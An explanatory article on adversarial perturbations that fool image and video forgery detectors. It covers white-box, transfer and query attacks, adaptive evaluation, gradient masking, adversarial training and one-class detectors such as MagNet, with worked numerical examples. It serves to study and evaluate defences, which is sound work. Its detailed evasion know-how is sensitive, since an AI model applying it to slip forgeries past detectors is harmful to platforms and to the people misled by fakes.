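# Decoy detectors and disjoint sub-networks as defences for forgery detectors

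## What a forgery detector does and how perturbations defeat it

A forgery detector is a model that scores an image or video as real or forged. Forgeries include pictures that a generative model made from scratch and real footage that someone manipulated, for instance by putting one person's face on another's body. Most detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of real and forged examples, and much of what they learn concerns faint statistical traces that generators leave in the pixels. They do very well on standard test collections but badly against adversarial perturbations, which are changes made to a forgery to fool the detector. Shifting pixels by a single brightness level, in a carefully chosen pattern, can be enough for the detector to call the forgery real.

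Two of the more unusual defences are meant to change what the attacker has to achieve. A decoy detector has a visible structure that draws standard attacks away from the rule that decides whether an image is forged. An ensemble of disjoint sub-networks divides the image's frequency content among several networks without overlap.

### A score, a threshold and two kinds of error

A detector is a function f that maps an image x to a number f(x), where a larger number means "more likely forged". It classifies the image as forged if f(x) is at least a threshold τ, and as real otherwise. In *RAID*, a benchmark of attacked images, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note that most current detectors fit this description whatever their architecture, with scores from 0 to 1.

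The detector can miss a forgery or flag a real image as fake. Moving τ reduces one error but increases the other, and the two errors harm different people. A missed forgery does the harm the forger intended, and the detector's approval makes the fake more credible, as Carlini and Farid (2020) point out in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*. A false alarm harms whoever took or posted the real image. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) warn in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection* that enough false alarms could destroy trust in online content.

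Suppose a platform checks a million photos, 1% of them forged, with a detector that wrongly flags 5% of real images. It flags 49,500 real photos and at most 10,000 forgeries, so about five in six flagged photos are real. Carlini and Farid use a 5% rate in some of their tests and call it high, given how rare synthetic images are. An operator will therefore want a high threshold for flagging an image, which leaves the scores of detected forgeries closer to the threshold, so an attacker doesn't have to lower them as much. A forger can also try more than once. If a detector catches 90% of forgeries, a forger who needs a convincing face, but not a particular one, will need ten uploads on average to get one through.

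Researchers often report measures that don't require choosing a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly picked forgery scores higher than a randomly picked real image. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every real image scores higher than every forgery. Average precision (AP) is calculated by sorting all images from highest to lowest score, finding the share of forgeries among the images down to and including each forgery, and averaging those shares. It ranges from 0 to 100% and, unlike AUC, depends on the mix of real and forged images in the test. Abdullah and colleagues cite an AP of up to 99.17% for one detector on images from generators it had not seen before. That figure measures how well the detector ranks unperturbed images and doesn't show how much a deliberate perturbation can change a score.

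### How many tiny changes add up

The perturbation δ is a list of changes, one per pixel value, so the detector receives x + δ. Researchers limit the size of δ with a norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an l2 limit allows a larger change to one value if the others change less. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the smallest change it can store is 1/255. Papers quote l-infinity limits such as 8/255.

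Neither norm measures how visible a perturbation is to a person. Eddoubi and colleagues compared their attacked images with the originals using structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical pictures, and found averages of 0.85 at a limit of 8/255 and 0.63 at 16/255. They decline to call their perturbations imperceptible, which seems right.

An attacker also needs to know which way to change each pixel, and usually works this out from the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A detector that gives a forgery a 99% chance of being forged has a loss of about 0.01 on it, and one that gives it a 1% chance has a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. To do this, the attacker uses the gradient of the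 loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each pixel value rises.

A linear detector shows why tiny changes are enough. Take a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels and let the score be a weighted sum,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b,

with the verdict "forged" whenever s is zero or more. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05. Some forgery scores 1.5, which the standard logistic conversion turns into an 82% probability of being forged. Now darken each pixel that has a positive weight by 1/255 and brighten each pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. One such change lowers the score by 0.05/255, or about 0.0002. But there are 10,000 of them and they all pull the same way, so the score drops by 10,000 × 0.05/255 ≈ 1.96 and lands at −0.46. The probability is now 39% and the verdict is "real", although no pixel has moved by more than one brightness level.

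Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Their typical effect grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so here the score would move by about 0.02, a hundred times less. Real detectors are not linear, but they respond roughly linearly to small changes and show the same contrast. In a control experiment by Eddoubi and colleagues, random noise cut the AUC of seven detectors by 10 to 16% of its original value on average, depending on the size limit. Optimised perturbations under the same limits cut it by 65 to 87%.

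### What the attacker knows, and the standard defence

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights, and so can compute the gradient exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without the weights, either by submitting images to the detector and learning from its outputs (a query attack) or by perturbing an image to fool a substitute model and hoping the detector makes the same error (a transfer attack). Transfer attacks also get around some defences that only make the detector's own gradient less useful (gradient masking), because the attacker uses the substitute's gradient instead.

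The usual measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked forgeries that the detector classifies as real. In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020), white-box attacks on video detectors had an average ASR of 99.05% on uncompressed video. Those perturbations did not survive ordinary video compression, so the researchers designed a second version that tolerates blurring, shifting and resizing. Their query attacker had access only to the detector's probabilities for each frame, and estimated the gradient from how those probabilities changed.

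Adversarial training is the standard defence. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current model and adds the perturbed images, with their correct labels, to the training data. Formally, the developer looks for the weights that minimise the average, over training images, of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause. In the linear example, the most an attacker can change the score is the size limit times the sum of the absolute weights, so adversarial training reduces that sum. This also shrinks the weights on faint but informative traces, which is one way to explain why accuracy on unperturbed images often falls. Carlini and Farid doubted that adversarial training alone would be enough for forgery detection, since it gave only limited robustness on ordinary image classification, which they considered the easier problem. Abdullah and colleagues tested it against forgeries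 that evade detection through altered content, such as added lipstick, without any added noise, and called it an effective temporary measure.

### The 2020 demonstration

Carlini and Farid showed how vulnerable forgery detectors were. Their main target was a detector by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues that had seemed unusually robust. Wang's group had trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on images from a single generator, yet it also recognised the output of ten others. Its AUC stayed above 0.94 even after JPEG compression and blurring.

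One of the images came from a prank in which a 17-year-old invented a congressional candidate named Andrew Walz, with a synthetic face and a verified Twitter account. The detector first rated the face 87% fake, but rated it 99% real after a perturbation that viewers cannot see.

| What the attacker altered | Access | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-order bit of the pixel values | White-box | 0.95 | 0.0005 |
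| One visible patch covering 1% of the image, the same for every forgery | White-box | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| One setting inside the image generator, the same for every forgery | White-box | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Lowest-order bits, computed on a substitute detector | Transfer | 0.96 | 0.22 |

(The starting values differ because the test images do.)

The small size of the perturbations is perhaps more telling than the final AUCs. With the detector set to flag 5% of real images as forged, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.1 cut the share of forgeries it caught to 0.1%. By comparison, changing every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by one level gives an l2 norm of about 1.5. Changes as small as 0.1 disappear when the file is saved, so Carlini and Farid also counted how many pixels needed their lowest-order bit flipped to fool the detector. For half of the forgeries, 1% of the pixels was enough. The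 attack could also make real photos look forged, but it needed close to 7% of the pixels to succeed on half of them.

Fooling an ordinary object classifier takes perturbations roughly ten times larger. Carlini and Farid averaged the perturbations that fooled Wang's forgery detector and found a regular grid matching the 8 by 8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned to rely on a compression artefact in its training data. A second detector, from a group that analysed the frequency content of images, was also vulnerable. Flipping the lowest bit of half the pixels cut its detection rate on one generator's forgeries from 99% to zero.

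The transfer result matters most in practice because a platform can keep its detector's weights secret, and a transfer attack doesn't need them. The substitute was a smaller network with a mediocre AUC of 0.85, but perturbations computed on it still lowered the better detector's performance to well below chance.

### Detectors attacked in 2025 and 2026

Many newer detectors build on large pretrained vision models, but they do no better under white-box attack. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors with perturbations limited to 16/255. The AUC fell to 0.00 for five of them and to 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two. The attacks perturbed the real images as well as the forged ones, which makes a complete reversal easier to reach than in the 2020 tests.

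Transfer is less uniform, and its success depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target. In October 2025, *MS-GAGA* (Ho, Lee and colleagues) reported success rates of 99.6% and 98.8% against two convolutional detectors, compared with 56% to 74% for two older attacks. These rates should be discounted somewhat because the two targets have similar architectures and each served as a substitute for the other, the method picked its final images partly by checking which ones fooled black-box detectors, and the average SSIM was only 0.69.

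Korgialas, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR++*, set a harder test in July 2026. Their attacker worked on three convolutional substitutes and never queried the target, a vision transformer, which processes images quite differently. The target classified more than 98% of untouched images correctly, but it classified 316 of 713 attacked forgeries as real, an ASR of 44.3%. On higher-quality forgeries the rate was 32.1%. The October 2025 method reached only 6.1% when Korgialas and colleagues ran it under the same no-query rule, so an attack that nearly always succeeds against a similar detector can rarely succeed against a different one. The newer attack closes part of that gap, but it also distorts images measurably, with successful ones averaging an SSIM of 0.69.

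Adversarial training cut the share of attacked forgeries that evaded the detector from 44.3% to 19.8% and left its accuracy on untouched images at 94.6%. These results may overstate the protection, because nobody tested an adaptive attack, which would be redesigned to counter the defence.

Perturbations also defeat detectors that have no trained classifier. Some of these detectors compress and rebuild an image with the autoencoder of a known image generator, and treat an unusually accurate reconstruction as a sign of forgery. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, perturbed forgeries so that they reconstruct badly. For all three detectors tested, the AUC generally fell to 0.5 or lower at perturbation limits of 3/255 or 4/255. The tests used only 300 forged and 100 real images.

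### More than one boundary

One of those three detectors has an optional second score, which measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the compressed image. This score was nearly useless on lightly perturbed forgeries but became more informative as the perturbation grew, because the changes that spoiled the reconstruction also pushed the image away from what the diffusion model had learned. Demchenko and colleagues found that adding the score weakened one of their two attacks considerably and the other much less.

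The linear example gives a rough idea of how much a second detector hinders an attacker. Suppose we add a detector with weights of the same size but unrelated signs, the forgery scores 1.5 on both, and an image is accepted as real only if both detectors accept it. At about half of the pixels, the two weights share a sign, so one change lowers both scores. At the other half, any change that lowers one score raises the other. With changes of 1/255, the attacker can lower both scores by at most 0.98, and both detectors still call the image forged. With changes of 2/255, the attacker can move the image across both decision boundaries (the sets of images whose scores lie exactly on the threshold), so both detectors call it real.

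So the second boundary doubles the attacker's effort but doesn't permanently block any attack. It also increases false positives. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of real images and their errors are independent, the pair flags nearly 10%. Actual detectors may also have more in common than detectors with unrelated weights would. When Eddoubi and colleagues computed perturbations against six detectors jointly, the AUC of a seventh, which the attack had not used, fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. An ensemble therefore offers little protection if one perturbation can fool all its models. The defender's problem is to make an attacker satisfy more than one decision boundary at once, when progress towards one so often brings progress towards the others.

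## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works

A detector with two decision boundaries can look secure because the tester attacked only one of them. Researchers use adaptive attacks to rule this out. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of all its details and limited only by the threat model. The threat model is the defender's statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For a forgery detector, it might be that the attacker wants a forgery classified as real, has the detector's weights, and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. If the designers change the defence to stop a particular attack, they need a new adaptive attack on the changed version.

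Neither more computing power nor access to the weights makes an attack adaptive. In the earlier example of two linear detectors, a forgery scores 1.5 on both and passes as real only if both scores fall below zero. Suppose a tester has all the weights but lowers only the first detector's score. At a limit of 2/255, the best perturbation changes all 10,000 pixels and lowers that score by 3.92, to −2.42. The second detector's weights have the same signs as the first's at only half of the pixels, so the effects cancel, its score stays at 1.5 and the image is still classed as forged. Running the attack for a thousand more steps wouldn't help, because it has already lowered the first score as far as the limit allows. An adaptive attack would instead lower whichever score is higher, which gets the forgery past both detectors at the same limit.

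### Gradient masking and its warning signs

An attack can also have the right objective but lack a usable gradient. A defence causes gradient masking if it makes gradients useless to standard attacks while small changes to an image can still cause misclassification. For example, if a detector's score is rounded to 0 or 1, a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the score, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. But rounding doesn't move the decision boundary, so a perturbation computed on the unrounded detector works as well as before.

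Gradient masking can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-image classifiers that, after training, often output probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. Limited numerical precision then made the gradients zero, so the attack needed a different loss function to work.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, each of which suggests that an attack is missing perturbations that exist:

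- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps, which has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker could have run the black-box attack too.
- The success rate stays below 100% when the tester removes the size limit. With no limit, an attacker could simply replace the forgery with a real photo.
- Random noise fools the model where the gradient-based attack fails.
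- A higher size limit doesn't raise the success rate, although it permits every perturbation that the lower limit did.

The last sign appeared in one of the ballot classifiers, where the attack's results did not change steadily as the limit rose. These signs can also expose a wrong objective. For example, the attack on only one of the two linear detectors would keep failing as the limit rose, because the second score would stay at 1.5.

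Masking can make a defence look much stronger than it is, as it did with thermometer encoding. This defence replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so a small change to the pixel either leaves the string unchanged or flips a digit. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported that the model still classified 80% of images correctly under their white-box attack. But perturbations transferred from another model cut this accuracy to 67%, which is the second warning sign. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the model using a smooth approximation of the encoding, which gave them a useful gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. A model trained adversarially without the encoding keeps about 50% accuracy under the same perturbation limit. The encoding had made the model less robust, because the model had trained against an attack that the masking weakened.

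The same team examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

### Judging a defence that makes random choices

The warning signs are less reliable for randomised defences, which also tend to defeat black-box attacks. Suppose a detector resizes each image by a random amount r before scoring it, so the same file can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. If a tester computes the gradient for a single value of r, the resulting perturbation may not work for other values. The right target is the average score over all values of r. The tester can estimate its gradient by averaging the gradients from several random draws.

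An attacker often needs to average over only a few random draws to defeat a randomised defence. One of the ICLR defences randomly switched off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only against an attack that takes a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten draws at each step and cut its accuracy to 0% at a perturbation limit of about 8/255. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image, with roughly 12,500 possible combinations of size and position. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and called an attack over many more combinations "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

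Average performance can still overstate the security of a randomised forgery detector, because a forger can upload the same file repeatedly. If a perturbed forgery passes one time in ten and the detector makes a new random choice for each upload, the chance of at least one success in twenty uploads is 88%. A detector without randomness would give the same verdict all twenty times. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) raises this objection to randomised defences generally and recommends that designers also test a version of their defence without the randomness.

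### Thirteen defences re-tested

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether these evaluations were sound. They selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each based on a different idea, such as modelling what each class looks like or building a diverse ensemble. Their attacks got past all thirteen, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of an undefended model.

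They first read each paper and its code for reasons why the defence might fail. They then used these reasons to build an objective that gradient descent could optimise, ran the attack, and revised it when it failed. Their attacks used only known tools and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own. For five of the thirteen defences, the lessons included the problem in the linear example, where the attack's objective doesn't track success and even a perfect optimiser could fail. Some designers had also combined their defence with adversarial training and reported a further gain, but many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, for the same reason as thermometer encoding. No single attack worked on every defence,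 and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing.

The team chose the thirteen defences for variety, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen can't be used to estimate how often defences fail. They also say that some of the ideas might help in another form. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked (those of the thirteenth never replied). An adaptive test by a defence's own designers is therefore fairly weak evidence that the defence works, even when done in good faith. The same problem has since come up with language models, where *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations of defences still use non-adaptive attacks.

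### What an evaluator may assume is secret

Security researchers usually justify assuming such a knowledgeable attacker by Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883 and holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret, such as an encryption key. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) set two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to a network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

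A detector's weights don't fit the first condition well, because replacing them means retraining, and a new network trained on similar data may well share the old one's weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues allow a defender to keep the weights secret, but they think the attacker in any credible threat model should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to query the model.

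The case for assuming more secrecy is that a social network can run a detector on its own servers without publishing the weights or showing anyone a score. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, consider white-box attacks largely unrealistic for this reason, and think that attacks needing many queries are often infeasible too. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, drew on the views of researchers, technology platforms, media organisations and civil society groups. They describe a dilemma in which detectors become easier to circumvent as more people gain access to them, and they found no single best policy.

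Secrecy makes attacks harder, but much less so if the attacker can guess the detector's architecture. Among detectors built on CLIP, a widely used pretrained image model, Eddoubi and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one fooled another at least 77.6% of the time. For detectors that work by reconstructing the image, Demchenko and colleagues point out that the attacker's only uncertainty is which autoencoders the defender uses. Keeping that secret helps little, because the attacker already has the autoencoder used to make the forgery, and a detector without it may miss the forgery even if the image is unperturbed.

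It also matters whether the forger or the defender acts first. Carlini and Farid give the example of a fact-checker who runs a new detector over old news photos, which the forger can no longer change. A platform that screens uploads has to deploy its detector first, so the forger can adapt to it. The platform might catch the forgery months later, but a social media post has most of its effect within hours.

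These are good reasons for an operator to keep a detector private, but they aren't evidence for a particular defence, because an operator can hide an undefended detector just as easily. Testing against an attacker with full knowledge shows what the design itself contributes. It also covers weaker attackers, since a defence that withstands every white-box attack within its threat model will withstand the black-box ones too, but the reverse doesn't hold.

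### When attacker and defender have different models and data

Serrano and colleagues measured how much less effective attacks become when the attacker knows less, and whether adversarial training helps against such an attacker. They adapted the DUMB method, which Alecci, Conti and colleagues introduced in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023). The name stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance of classes, and the method sorts attacks by which of these the attacker and defender share. Serrano and colleagues kept the classes balanced and varied the other two.

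They trained five deepfake detectors on FaceForensics++, a dataset of face videos manipulated by four methods. They then computed perturbations of at most 9/255 on each detector and tested them on all five. The attacks were FGSM, which takes a single gradient step; PGD, which takes several; and FPBA, which also targets the image's frequency content. They repeated the tests on Celeb-DF-V2, whose forgeries come from a face-swapping method absent from the training data. The attack success rate (ASR) in this study is the share of all attacked images that the detector misclassified.

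PGD was the most effective attack on undefended detectors. On the familiar dataset, its ASR was 99.6% when the attacker used the target's own architecture and 89.8% with a different one. On the new dataset, the figures were 65.1% and 66.7%.

The researchers then retrained the detectors from scratch with perturbed images making up a fifth of the training data. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the detectors and the three attacks.

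| Attacks used in training | Models used to perturb the training images | Familiar data, same architecture | Familiar data, different architecture | New data, same architecture | New data, different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | Same architecture | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FGSM | Same architecture | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FPBA | Same architecture | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
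| FPBA | Several architectures | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| All three | Same architecture | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three | Several architectures | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Adversarial training always helped on familiar data, and varied training attacks helped most, but it often did harm on new data. When attacker and defender shared an architecture, six of the eight training regimes tested raised the ASR on new data, and only the two based on FPBA lowered it. Serrano and colleagues describe their most varied regime as giving modest reductions in ASR on new data, but their figures show slight increases.

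They suspect that the retrained detectors had overfitted to the traces of particular attacks. A test that left FPBA out of training supports this. When the architectures matched, detectors trained on PGD and FGSM misclassified 64.1% of the FPBA images on the new dataset, compared with 45.5% for undefended detectors. Tests on unperturbed images would not have revealed this problem, because the AUC stayed above 0.94 on familiar data and rose from 0.80 to between 0.82 and 0.83 on new data.

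The researchers computed all the test perturbations on the original, undefended detectors and never attacked the retrained ones directly, so the 1.1% in the table isn't evidence of near-complete protection against a white-box attacker who adapts to the defence. Their PGD attack also took only four steps. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

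The results on new data also have problems. A detector with an AUC of about 0.80 would probably misclassify a quarter or more of the images without any attack, so part of the roughly 50% ASR is ordinary error. The experiment also doesn't establish Serrano and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker doesn't need access to the defender's data distribution, because the attacker's and defender's models had all trained on FaceForensics++ and only the test images changed. The increases in ASR after retraining are harder to dismiss, since the detectors had become slightly better at ranking unperturbed images from the same dataset.

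### Questions to put to any defence

- What does the attacker want, know and have permission to change, and by how much?
- Did someone design an attack for this defence after its details were final, and does success at the attack's objective mean that the final verdict changes?
- Does the success rate climb to 100% as the size limit grows, and do white-box attacks beat black-box attacks and random noise?
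- Would twice as many steps make the attack more successful?
- If the defence makes random choices, did the testers average over them, and how many attempts does the attacker get?
- If the defence depends on a secret, can the operator replace it easily, and can an attacker discover it through queries?
- How many real images does the defence wrongly flag, and does it do better than adversarial training alone?
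- Has anyone other than its designers tried to break it?

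## Detectors that model what real images look like

Most forgery detectors learn from two sets of images, real and forged, and place a boundary between them. Since users can upload anything, the boundary has to extend across the whole space of possible images, but the training data fix its position only near the training images. An image unlike both sets is classified more or less arbitrarily. An attacker can exploit this by altering a forgery until it falls in a region without training images that happens to be on the real side of the boundary.

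A one-class detector learns only from real images, instead of learning to separate them from known fakes, and rejects images that are too far from them. It estimates a density p(x), which measures how common images like x are among real ones, and accepts x if p(x) is at least some cutoff t. It labels all other images as forged, including those from future generators. A two-class detector in effect compares the density of real images at x with that of forged ones, but both are close to zero when x resembles few images of either kind.

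The case for enclosing real images depends on two claims. The first is that the attacker can no longer use the empty regions, which is true almost by definition. The second is that the attacker must now make a forgery statistically resemble a real image, and can't do so easily.

### A line and a circle

Suppose a detector reduces each image to two features. Among real images, the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Known fakes have the same spread but centre on (4, 0). A two-class detector puts its threshold halfway, at 2 on the first feature, and ignores the second, which doesn't help separate the two groups. A one-class detector draws a circle around the origin that holds 95% of real images, with radius √(−2 ln 0.05) ≈ 2.45.

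A new generator produces a forgery at (0, 6). The two-class detector accepts it as real even without any perturbation, although real images almost never have a feature value of 6. The forgery lies 3.55 outside the circle, so here the enclosure helps a great deal.

The circle helps much less with a forgery at (4, 3). This forgery has to move 2.0 to the left to pass the two-class detector. It lies 5 from the origin, so it has to move 5 − 2.45 = 2.55 to enter the circle, which is 28% further. Part of that difference arises because the circle flags 5% of real images, while the line flags only 2.3%. If we move the line to 1.64, so that it also flags 5%, the forgery has to move 2.36 to pass it, and the circle's advantage shrinks to 8%.

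For a typical known fake at (4, 0), the circle is worse than the adjusted line. The fake has to move only 1.55 to enter the circle, compared with 2.36 to cross the line, because the circle extends as far towards the known fakes as in any other direction. The circle also misses about 4% of unperturbed known fakes, compared with about 1% for the line. Both weaknesses arise because the circle ignores what is known about forgeries.

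Real detectors use hundreds or thousands of features, and these rarely follow a distribution as convenient as a normal one. The decoy detector avoids this problem by training a network so that its outputs follow a distribution chosen in advance. Distance in feature space also doesn't measure how much an attacker must change the image, because a small change to many pixels can move a feature a long way.

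### One and a half classes

*Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2019) tried to combine the accuracy of a two-class classifier, which learns to separate real images from manipulated ones, with the security of a one-class classifier, which models only real images. The design came from Biggio and colleagues, who proposed it in 2015 for detecting spam and malware. The task was simpler than deepfake detection: the detector had to distinguish untouched photos from ones that had been enlarged, smoothed with a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood) or given stronger local contrast.

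The detector first computes 686 features that record how differences between neighbouring pixels occur together. Three classifiers then score these features in parallel:

- a two-class classifier that learned from real and manipulated images,
- a one-class classifier that learned from real images only,
- a one-class classifier that learned from manipulated images only.

A fourth classifier makes the decision from the three scores. It is also a one-class classifier, trained on the scores of real images, so an image passes if its combination of scores is similar to the combinations real images produce.

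All four are support vector machines, an older type of classifier that compares each new image with selected training examples. For the one-class versions, the score is

f(x) = α₁e^(−γ‖x − x₁‖²) + … + αₙe^(−γ‖x − xₙ‖²) + b,

where x₁ to xₙ are the training examples. Each example adds a bump centred on itself, with height αᵢ, and the classifier accepts x if the bumps add up to more than −b. A large γ makes the bumps narrow, so the classifier accepts little beyond near-copies of its training examples, while a small γ gives a smooth, rounded region. Barni and colleagues chose these settings by testing on both kinds of image, and weighted a missed manipulation four times as heavily as a false alarm (nine times for the final classifier). Even the one-class parts therefore owe something to known manipulations.

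They used 7,997 uncompressed camera photos, 5,000 of them for training. For each type of manipulation, they attacked 100 manipulated images with full knowledge of the detector. The table gives the AUC without an attack and the average squared change per pixel, in brightness levels, that the attack needed.

| Manipulation | AUC, two-class | AUC, one-class (real images) | AUC, combined | Change to fool two-class | Change to fool combined |
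|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Median filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Local contrast | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

Perturbations aimed at the two-class classifier fooled it every time but never fooled the combined detector. This is weak evidence of security, because the attack stopped as soon as it crossed the two-class boundary. When Barni and colleagues attacked the combined detector, they fooled it on every image for all three manipulations.

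The attack did need larger changes to the image, with the squared change rising by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7. (The ratios in the paper's text don't match its table.) Taking square roots gives a rise of roughly 26% to 65% in the typical change per pixel, and the lower figure is close to the 28% in the two-feature example. The typical change still remained below one brightness level.

Of the perturbed images that the combined detector accepted, its classifier for real images accepted only 1% to 23%, depending on the manipulation. Barni and colleagues read this as confirmation that one-class classifiers are harder to attack. But the attack didn't target that classifier, and the experiments don't include one that did, so the low rates don't show how well it would resist a direct attack. The result does show that the combined detector can accept an image that falls outside the region meant to enclose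 real photos. Barni and colleagues attribute the attack's success mainly to the two-class score, which the perturbations had pushed far past its threshold.

The combination is better at fixing one-class detectors' lower accuracy on images that haven't been attacked. After JPEG compression at quality 85, the real-image classifier detected enlargement with 71% accuracy, compared with 90% for the two-class classifier and 88% for the combined detector. The design therefore makes attacks modestly harder while losing very little accuracy, at least on this narrow task.

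### Can an attacker imitate real images?

Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested the claim that the statistics of real images are hard to imitate in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*. Detectors often exploit differences between generated faces and photos in brightness range and fine detail. The attack, StatAttack, adjusts exposure, blur and noise so that a set of forgeries has nearly the same feature distribution as a set of real images.

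To measure the remaining difference, StatAttack uses the maximum mean discrepancy. Given a function k that scores how similar two images' features are, its square is

MMD² = (average k between two real images) + (average k between two forgeries) − 2 × (average k between a real image and a forgery).

This is zero if a forgery resembles real images as much as they resemble each other. In the two-feature example, a perfect imitation would shift every known fake by 4.0, so that the fakes centre on the origin. That is a larger shift than crossing the line or entering the circle requires, but afterwards no detector that relies on those two features could do better than chance.

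Hou and colleagues attacked four pixel-based and two frequency-based detectors, using forgeries from four sources. With access to the target detector, the stronger version of StatAttack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time against the pixel-based detectors and 88% to 98% against the frequency-based ones. Standard white-box attacks did about as well on the pixel-based detectors. Imitation made the difference when attacks were transferred between detectors. StatAttack perturbations computed on one pixel-based detector, a ResNet, fooled the other three 42% to 90% of the time, compared with 10% to 60% for PGD.

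The same perturbations succeeded only 12% to 23% of the time against the two frequency-based detectors. This was still better than PGD, which stayed below 8%, but the low rate suggests that the forgeries had come to resemble real images mainly in the features the attack measured. An attacker can imitate the statistics in one detector's features and still leave traces that another detector picks up. As the white-box results show, a defender can exploit this only while the attacker doesn't know which statistics matter.

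Hou and colleagues tested six two-class detectors and none that enclose real images in a region, but their result is still relevant to that kind of detector. If forgeries had exactly the same distribution as real images in some set of features, a region of those features that holds 95% of real images would also hold 95% of forgeries. StatAttack only approximates this match, but a partial match can be enough to move a forgery into the region.

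### MagNet, a model of normal images

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017), the best-documented attempt to model what normal images look like, comes from ordinary image classification. It is based on the idea that normal images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values, and that adversarial perturbations push them off it. It learns this surface with autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The autoencoders train only on normal images, so they should rebuild those well and others badly.

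MagNet uses the autoencoders to rebuild each image, and a detector rejects the image if the rebuilt version differs too much from the original. A "reformer" then replaces each accepted image with its rebuilt version, which is meant to pull it back to the surface and remove any small perturbation. For photos, MagNet also compares the classifier's outputs on the original and rebuilt images, which should barely differ for a normal image. Barni and colleagues mention a video forgery detector that similarly treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of forgery.

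Meng conceded that white-box attacks defeat MagNet, and found that they reduced accuracy to zero. Meng claimed that MagNet defends against a weaker attacker, who has the classifier's weights and knows that MagNet protects it, but doesn't have the autoencoders' weights. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each image. With this defence, accuracy under the weaker attack rose to 80%.

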